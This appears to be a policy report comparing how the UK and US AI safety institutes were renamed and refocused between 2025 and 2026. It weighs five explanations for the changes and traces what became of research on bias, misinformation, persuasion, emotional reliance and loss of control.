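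The moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. This matters because ordinary chatbots are getting warmer too. The researchers tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like their test model at λ = 0.28. A third of the participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

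The AI Security Institute also studied how users react to outages of the companion app CharacterAI. In an online community for its users, negative posts rose sharply during outages, and some people described symptoms of withdrawal. These are the most upset users and are probably not typical.

The institute also funds outside research on the subject. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin won a major grant to study chatbots as companions, according to Trinity College Dublin's *AI companions*. The institute part-funded a survey of how 2,000 people use language models in everyday life, described in the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*.

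The AI Security Institute has published nothing on institutions comparable to the trials on persuasion and attachment. It did make "critical overreliance" one of its four priorities for research on society, meaning the danger that energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend so heavily on AI that an error spreads through the whole system. It funds work on this through its Challenge Fund, and its 2026 partnership with Microsoft includes research on societal resilience. Its grants include work on jobs, as they did before the renaming. The environment, which Birtwistle also mentioned, is not among its six risk areas.

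### How "bias" changed its meaning in the United States

In March 2025, before the US institute was renamed, *Wired* reported that members of its research consortium had received a new version of their cooperative agreement. The new version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. It also dropped the tasks of tracing where online content comes from and labelling AI-generated content.

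The old agreement had encouraged members to help find and correct models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth. So the centre had planned some work on bias through its members, though none of its own tests covered it. It is unknown whether any member stopped a project because of the new wording, since members mostly paid for their own research.

Trump extended the change on 23 July 2025 with the AI Action Plan, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework, first published in 2023, is a voluntary guide that many companies use to organise their checks on AI. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, one of which is that it is fair, "with harmful bias managed". Read literally, the instruction does not require NIST to remove that phrase, because a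 company can measure unfair treatment without referring to DEI. But an official working under a president hostile to DEI might well cut more than the plan requires. The instruction on misinformation is harder to avoid, because NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI has a whole section on the integrity of information.

It is unclear how much of this NIST has carried out. On 30 September 2026 its main AI page still listed the framework prominently, with a proposal for a new version for critical infrastructure, but the listing does not show whether NIST has removed the words at issue.

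Trump also signed an order on "preventing woke AI" that day. It requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful about facts and history and to be politically neutral, meaning that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers. One of the order's examples of "woke AI" was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. The White House budget office issued guidance in December on writing the conditions into contracts. The order does not apply to models that companies sell to the public, though a developer may not want to maintain a separate version for the government.

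"Bias" now meant both unequal treatment and political slant, which call for different tests. A researcher can test for unequal treatment by changing one detail, such as a name, and comparing the model's answers with each other. Testing for political slant requires deciding what a neutral answer would be, and people disagree about that. The centre avoided this problem in its early reports on Chinese models by counting only how often the models repeated one party's narratives.

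A model can pass a test for discrimination and fail one for ideological bias, or the reverse. Correcting discrimination can also look like introducing ideological bias. If a developer adjusts a model so that it stops marking down black applicants, some people may see this as removing discrimination and others as building in an ideology. In the UK, DSIT warned that some technical corrections may count as positive discrimination, which equality law restricts.

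The order partly addresses unequal treatment, since its definition of DEI includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex. But its neutrality condition concerns what developers *intentionally* put into a model, and most of the bias in CV rankings is probably an unintended result of the training data.

### One hiring model in two countries

An employer might use a frontier model that rates equally qualified job applicants differently depending on the ethnicity their names suggest. A rejected applicant is unlikely to find out, because nobody sees how the model would have rated the same CV under another name. So it matters whether a public body makes that comparison before the model reaches employers or only investigates afterwards.

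In 2024, the UK institute could have tested the model for bias before release. DSIT had told it to concentrate on the most advanced AI, and its remit included biased outputs. But the only bias tests it published were the demonstrations for the Bletchley summit, so it would probably have spent the time on tests related to cyber attacks or biology. In 2026, testing for bias is outside the institute's focus, and no other public body is responsible for it.

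The second line of defence, existing law, has hardly changed. The Equality Act applies to an employer whether a person or a model ranks the applicants, and an applicant can go to an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Act. The Information Commissioner's Office, which polices the use of personal data, audited AI recruitment tools in 2024 and found that some guessed applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names. In December 2025 both regulators wrote, in DSIT's account of the Challenge, that they were still working on AI. The commission said it would concentrate on the areas of greatest risk, so it might not take up a case about a single employer's software.

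In 2024, no US federal body was testing models for this kind of bias before release. The centre could have encouraged a consortium member to do so, and NIST's framework told developers to look for such bias themselves. By 2026, the centre probably could no longer encourage that testing. A federal agency buying the model would now have to ask for evidence that it was politically neutral, which the developer might well be able to provide.

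In 2024, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would have been the obvious agency to investigate an applicant's complaint about the hiring model. American law recognises disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of race, and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without good reason. Disparate impact does not require proof of intent. The hiring model could involve either kind of discrimination, but an employer who did not know what the software was doing is much easier to pursue for disparate impact. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the commission then told its staff to close its existing ones.

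In 2026, the federal commission would still look at the case if there were signs of deliberate discrimination. Otherwise the applicant would have to sue privately or rely on state or local rules, where they existed. California has applied its civil rights rules to automated hiring tools since October 2025, and New York City has required yearly bias audits of some of them since 2023. The change in federal civil-rights enforcement was unrelated to the centre's name, and it affected this applicant more than anything the centre did.

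### The verdict for each subject

Bias is the hardest British case to classify. This report classes the testing of frontier models for bias as *dropped*, although the institute had published no such work for a year before Kyle ruled it out. It was not *moved*, because neither of the two programmes Kyle named took it over. One closed, and the other supports private auditors. Regulators still deal with discrimination by employers, as they did before the institute existed.

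The American work on misinformation is also classed as *dropped*, because other government bodies that might have taken it on were ending their own work on the subject. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation cancelled research grants on misinformation. The centre never published on emotional reliance on AI, but in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded information from seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

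| Subject | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped for frontier models; regulators still handle cases of discrimination | Dropped from the centre's research agreements; narrowed in federal enforcement, with some states and cities more active |
| Misinformation | Kept, on a smaller scale than persuasion | Dropped |
| Persuasion | Kept and expanded | No published work by the centre under any of its names |
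| Emotional reliance | Kept and expanded | Never the centre's subject; the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry |
| Effects on institutions | Kept, mainly through grants and partnerships | No published work by the centre under any of its names |

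## Why the institutes were renamed, and how to test each explanation

Neither government has published a record of how it chose the new names. To test an explanation, a reader has to work out what it would lead one to expect and compare that with what the two bodies did. Five explanations are in circulation:

- Accuracy: the new name simply fits the work better, as Peter Kyle and Ian Hogarth said of the UK institute.
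- Shielding: giving up bias and the word "safety" protected the work on catastrophic risks from hostile politicians. The newsletter Transformer made this case.
- Growth: governments wanted economic growth and good relations with AI companies. Paulo Carvão, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues this about the US centre.
- Defence: defence and security agencies took control of the agenda. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, comes closest to this view.
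- Washington: Donald Trump's return to power drove both changes. David Meyer of Fortune read the British renaming this way.

### Paris, Munich and Washington

Britain renamed its institute at the end of the week in which Vice President Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris. On Tuesday 11 February 2025 he told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that growth should benefit workers. He also warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that America "cannot and will not accept that". The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site, quotes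 him as adding that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Sixty nations, including France, China and India, endorsed its call for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. The British government said it had concerns about national security and "global governance". That Friday in Munich, Kyle announced the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

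Trump's election the previous November is a more plausible cause of the renaming than Vance's speech. By Friday, three days after the speech, Kyle had a joint team with the Home Office, a list of defence partners and a company agreement ready to announce. Three days is very little time to arrange all that, but he had three months after the election.

The American renaming took longer, and the planned name changed shortly before the announcement. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the name the administration was then planning to use. One of its sources had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Trump administration officials were apparently still willing to keep the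 word "safety" at the end of May, which counts against the explanation that the institute was renamed only to remove that word.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists the predictions, and its last two rows give the findings on the two bodies. Some predictions are a matter of judgement, because the people who hold these views rarely say what would prove them wrong.

| | Subjects kept | Subjects dropped | Publication | Funding | Treatment of companies |
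|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everything active | Only what had already lapsed | No change | No change | No change |
| Shielding | All catastrophic risks, including loss of control | Bias, and whatever else conservatives attack | Continues, in the language of security | Safe from cuts | No change |
| Growth | Work that helps customers trust AI | Work that leads to costs or rules | Fewer embarrassing results | More for standards and adoption | Partners, with no compulsion |
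| Defence | Weapons, cyber attacks, foreign models | Societal harms | More secrecy | Rises, partly through security agencies | Suppliers, with quick approval |
| Washington | Security and rivalry with China | Bias and misinformation, in both countries | Little about American models | Cut in the US | Lenient towards American firms |
| **Found in the UK** | All catastrophic risks, persuasion, misinformation, emotional reliance | Bias in frontier models | More, including bad news about American models | About £60 million a year (estimate) | Voluntary tests; no power to demand models |
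| **Found in the US** | Cyber, chemistry, probably biology; less on loss of control | Bias, misinformation | Evaluations of Chinese models only, and none since July 2026 | Flat, at up to $10 million | Voluntary tests; more agreements |

Two of the American findings come partly from Goldman (2026), *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. In 2024 an appropriations bill included up to $10 million to set up the centre, and in January 2026 Congress again approved up to $10 million. The ceiling stayed the same although the president and the centre's name had changed, so the funding supports neither the Washington explanation, which predicts a cut, nor the defence explanation, which predicts a rise.

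Goldman also reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It had published about half a dozen under both names. The gap suggests that the centre was testing far more than it disclosed, even before the reported order to stop publishing.

### A name that fits the work

The UK institute's range of subjects fits well with the explanation that it was renamed to describe its work more accurately. The institute continued almost everything it was doing in February 2025, and the one subject it dropped had been inactive for a year.

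This explanation accounts less well for the changes in wording. Politico found that the institute had also edited its website, and Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* relays the changes. The page now gave "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts" as a reason for testing models. It no longer mentioned "unequal outcomes" or "harming individual welfare", and it replaced "public accountability" with keeping the public "safe and secure". These edits made the page less accurate. The institute was studying persuasion at the time and later studied attachment to chatbots, which is research on individual welfare by any ordinary reading. Whoever edited the page was probably thinking more about its readers than about the institute's research.

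Lutnick did not claim that his new name for the institute was more accurate, but some observers treated it as a new label for the same body. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". FedScoop listed the centre's core responsibilities among several activities that had continued from the Biden years despite the change in rhetoric. These observers were largely right that the tasks had continued. But the tasks cannot have determined the name, because within a week the administration had two very different names for roughly the same duties.

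### A shield for work on catastrophic risks

Transformer argued that heavy pressure in 2023 to treat AI ethics and AI safety as one subject gave Republicans who disliked the work on bias a reason to vote against the whole package. A government that wants lasting support for work on catastrophic risks should therefore, it argued, separate the two and call the part it keeps "security". On this view, the British announcement was a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks, though many critics saw it as a move away from them. The newsletter considered bias important but "politically intractable in the near future".

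American events before Trump's return support the premise. In 2024 the Senate commerce committee passed a bill, endorsed by OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, to establish the US centre in law. According to Transformer, the committee also adopted an amendment by Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican, to stop federal agencies from issuing guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Cruz later investigated the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum over federal grants. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* puts "safety" in quotation marks and links it to grants for the "equitable use of AI". By early 2025 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, judged that Cruz seemed to oppose the bill for the centre altogether.

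Republicans friendlier to the US institute were already avoiding the word "safety". Jay Obernolte's 2024 bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, as Axios noted just before the British announcement. The institute's defenders also adapted their arguments. After the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American confidence, Brookings published a case for making the institute a permanent part of Trump's AI Action Plan because it contributed to innovation and trust.

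The shielding explanation predicts the British institute's research subjects better than any other explanation except accuracy. The institute kept its work on loss of control, dropped bias, and grew. But a Labour government had no obvious reason to attack its own institute, so the threat could only have come from Washington, which could not close a British body but could restrict its access to American models. Washington restricted that access in September 2026, for about a month, and the word "security" in the institute's name made no difference.

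The US institute faced a real threat of cuts, but it had escaped Elon Musk's cost-cutters by March 2025, three months before it was renamed. The new name may have helped it survive after that, but its published work on loss of control shrank, and a renaming meant to protect the institute's work should have preserved it. Lutnick's complaint about "censorship and regulations" would also be an odd thing to say about a body he was trying to protect.

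### Growth and the companies

Kyle himself gave economic growth as a reason, saying in the UK government press release that the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". A new Sovereign AI unit arranged the Anthropic agreement in the same release. The agreement covered the use of Claude in public services and scientific research, and ministers hoped to sign similar ones with other leading companies. Meyer adds that the government would use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to plan for changes in the workforce, and that neither side gave any financial terms.

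The British institute has published embarrassing findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This is evidence against the cynical view that a government courting a company will keep its testers from embarrassing that company.

Legislation is better evidence for the growth explanation. In November 2024 Kyle said he would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding within a year. The weekend before the renaming, he was confident that Trump would not object, according to a *Times* interview quoted by Transformer. By late March the bill had not appeared. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Chi Onwurah's committee had asked the science minister whether the delay was a response to Vance and Musk's criticism of Europe's rules. A spokesperson said the government still intended to legislate and was refining its proposals to encourage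 innovation and investment. At the end of 2026 the institute still cannot require companies to provide a model, which has benefited them far more than the change of name.

A government motivated by growth can still fund work on catastrophic risks. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the first grants under the institute's new name. The grants funded research that included how to keep oversight and control of very capable systems, and the government justified them on the grounds of public confidence, adoption and growth. Kyle had made the same connection in Munich, saying businesses would use AI only if they could trust it.

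### Carvão's reading of the American change

Carvão (2025), writing the day after Lutnick's announcement, was fairly mild, saying that it confirmed the new administration's commitment to AI standards and moved the emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) were much harsher in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They argue that the renaming moved the centre from an approach built on long-term risk and public accountability to one that puts innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all".

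The best evidence that OpenAI influenced the US change is the company's March 2025 response to a White House request for comments on the planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute as a single, efficient "front door" to the government for AI companies. In June the Department of Commerce made the renamed centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". The match is close, but a new administration that favoured business might have had the idea on its own.

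Carvão and colleagues also analysed all 10,068 comments that the White House received. They found that 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported moving faster, while close to 94% of those from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. They conclude that the renaming ignored civil society, but these figures are weak evidence for that. People who send comments to the White House are not a representative sample of the public, and they were commenting on national AI policy months before Lutnick announced the new name. Most of the large companies' submissions were also not counted as supporting moving faster.

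Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that the core mission continued, which is better supported on testing than on priorities. The centre kept testing models, but Lutnick also gave it new duties to promote American standards and oppose foreign rules, which were clearly not part of the old mission. Carvão and colleagues urged the centre to preserve long-term safety research, but its published work has become thinnest in that area. Their fear of "speed over scrutiny" looks less well founded after more than 40 evaluations, although the public has seen few of the results.

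### Defence and the AI Now Institute's objection

Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, focused on a part of Kyle's announcement that most commentators passed over, the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. She read it as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security, soon after several large AI companies had announced plans to supply models for such work. She objected that the models are themselves a security risk, because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they were trained on. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would allow these systems to be approved before they were ready. She argued that proper evaluation has to be independent of partnerships with industry.

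One reply is that the institute does not approve models. Kyle said in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". He also reported that the safeguards of every model the institute had tested were vulnerable to attempts to bypass them, so no supplier could use the results as a certificate. Khlaaf's point about independence is harder to answer. The institute tests models that companies provide voluntarily, and its minister announced a commercial partnership with one of those companies on the same day as the new name. A ministry buying AI for military use could treat a favourable test result as approval, even if the testers did not intend it as one.

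Others worried that "security" would come to mean only protection against bad people. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is safe. It considered the name unimportant as long as the US institute also kept working on technical risks. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation took a similar view of the British change, saying in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." By that standard, the UK institute has done well, but the US centre has fallen short on loss of control.

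If defence interests had captured the UK institute, it would probably have become more secretive and given up its research on society. Instead, it published more and ran large trials on persuasion and attachment. Kyle had said Britain could not publicly discuss its tests of foreign models, but the institute later published several results on Chinese ones. In 2026 it moved to the Cabinet Office, not the Ministry of Defence.

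The American record fits the defence explanation much better, at least from June 2026. The NSA took over a classified benchmark, the centre's reports stopped, and senior officials reportedly prepared to move closer to the national cyber director. Goldman writes that the administration's renewed interest in testing was less about ethics or existential danger than about immediate risks to national security. But all of this happened about a year after Lutnick chose the name, so the explanation accounts better for what happened to the centre than for why he renamed it.

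### Washington's change of government

Part of this explanation is clearly true of the US centre, because Trump's commerce secretary renamed it and, according to the press release, acted "under the direction of President Trump". It is still uncertain how far the president's politics determined the centre's work.

In spring 2026 the administration partly reversed its position. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and officials who had criticised Biden's oversight of AI began to plan similar oversight. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said in May that the government was studying how to release models "after they've been proven safe", as with a new medicine. Goldman quotes Rumman Chowdhury, whom Britain's taskforce had once presented as a research director, calling the reversal a "180". Chowdhury also feared that evaluations would become a political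 tool. The order that Trump signed in June was voluntary, but alarm about Mythos had still changed American policy on testing more than either institute's new name had.

The third name is easy to explain because the president ordered the government to stop writing "AI". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as part of an effort by Trump and technology executives to change the public story about AI. The campaign reached far beyond NIST. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 13 November a journalist asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might have caused a failure that had grounded every flight in the country. Mullin first corrected the word, saying "We call it 'SI' around here". Because the campaign was so broad, we can infer little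 about one small centre from its third name.

The British case is less clear. Meyer thought Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and Transformer described the renaming as primarily an attempt to "suck up" to him. The best evidence for this view is Kyle's promise that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute had never worked on it, but three days earlier Vance had attacked governments for policing "so-called misinformation", and an American conservative might well have wanted the reassurance.

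If Kyle was trying to please Washington, he did it mainly by changing the language used about the institute, rather than its work. The institute continued to study misinformation and to publish unwelcome findings about American models. In the same speech, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", and Lutnick's list later left that subject out.

*Position* (2026), a paper on whether tests can verify claims about AI safety, compares the two renamings with the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It argues that each change had its own cause, but that all of them shifted the main public theme away from testing for catastrophic risks. France and India hosted the later summits, so Washington can hardly have driven the whole trend. However, the argument is about public themes, and the UK institute published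 more on catastrophic risks after the theme had changed.

### Where the explanations overlap

In Britain, the shielding and Washington explanations both predict that a minister would drop bias as a topic, mention free speech and adopt the word "security". They differ on whether Kyle wanted to protect the research or to please the president. He may have wanted both, as Transformer believed. Only a case in which the two aims conflicted could distinguish the explanations. The closest is loss of control, which Kyle kept as a topic although Washington had not asked for it. That fits the shielding and accuracy explanations equally well, because the institute was already working on the subject.

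In the United States, the growth and defence explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because officials would publish reports on Chinese models and withhold reports on American ones whether they wanted to protect American companies or protect secrets. In either case they would also prefer voluntary agreements, since a company is more open with a partner than with an inspector. If officials released a report that criticised an American model's behaviour but left out the technical details, that would be evidence against the growth explanation. Withholding a result that contained no sensitive information would be evidence against the defence explanation.

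British growth and security policy overlap by design. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes early access to models as serving both national security and growth, and notes that an assurance industry employing more than 12,500 people has grown up around the institute. A minister who believes this need not choose between the two motives, so there may be no single "real" motive for researchers to find.

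### Open argument or outside interest?

Governments are entitled to change their priorities, but a change deserves more suspicion when ministers make it on behalf of someone outside government and give the public a different reason. Five questions help to distinguish an ordinary change from a suspicious one: who made the decision, what reasons they published, whom they consulted, who gained, and whether a successor can reverse it.

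In Britain, Kyle decided to rename the institute and said so in the first person. Another minister could quickly reverse it. None of the four texts that explain the decision mentions a consultation. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) appealed to "public expectations" but cited no survey or other evidence of them. He never gave relations with Washington as a reason. The institute gained partners and a clearer role in fighting crime. Anthropic gained an agreement, but nothing published suggests that the company asked for or needed the new name.

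*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, is more critical, arguing that the renaming removed "civil society concerns" from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge it. The criticism is fair about bias but otherwise too broad, since persuasion and emotional reliance, which remain in scope, are also civil society concerns. Overall, the British decision looks like a change of emphasis that Kyle argued for openly, though he left out one probable motive.

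Lutnick was more candid about whose interests he had in mind. He called the new centre "pro-innovation" in his press release and promised innovators fewer limits. Voters can judge a policy that openly favours an industry, though his complaint about censorship gave them a misleading reason for it. He did not mention a consultation in his statement. The companies gained a contact in government, and officials at the White House and the NSA later gained influence. A future commerce secretary could reverse all of this, unless Congress first passes the bill to put the centre into law.

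The decisions of 2026 look worse than the renaming when judged by these five questions. Officials gave no public reason for removing the page about the testing agreements or for the reported order to stop publishing, so nobody can compare the reasons with the results.

### The missing evidence

The dates and contents of a few documents would settle more than reading more speeches. In Britain, the most useful would be the advice civil servants gave Kyle before the announcement. If they proposed the name before November 2024, Trump's election cannot have caused it. If they discussed how Washington would react, the shielding or flattery explanation would be much stronger. Records of the talks with Anthropic would show whether anyone connected the agreement to the institute's remit.

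The key papers for the US centre are the drafts of the release from the last week of May 2025. Comparing them with the final version would show whether the duties to resist foreign regulation and assess foreign competitors appeared at the same time as the new name, and perhaps who added them. The testing agreements that the department renegotiated would show whether companies had narrowed what the centre may test.

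There are also no named accounts from people who worked in the two bodies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, left four months before the renaming and joined Anthropic, so she would know little about the final choice and has a professional reason to be discreet about the rest. Staff who stayed through the spring of 2025 would be better witnesses, because they could say whether managers told them to stop any project, and when.
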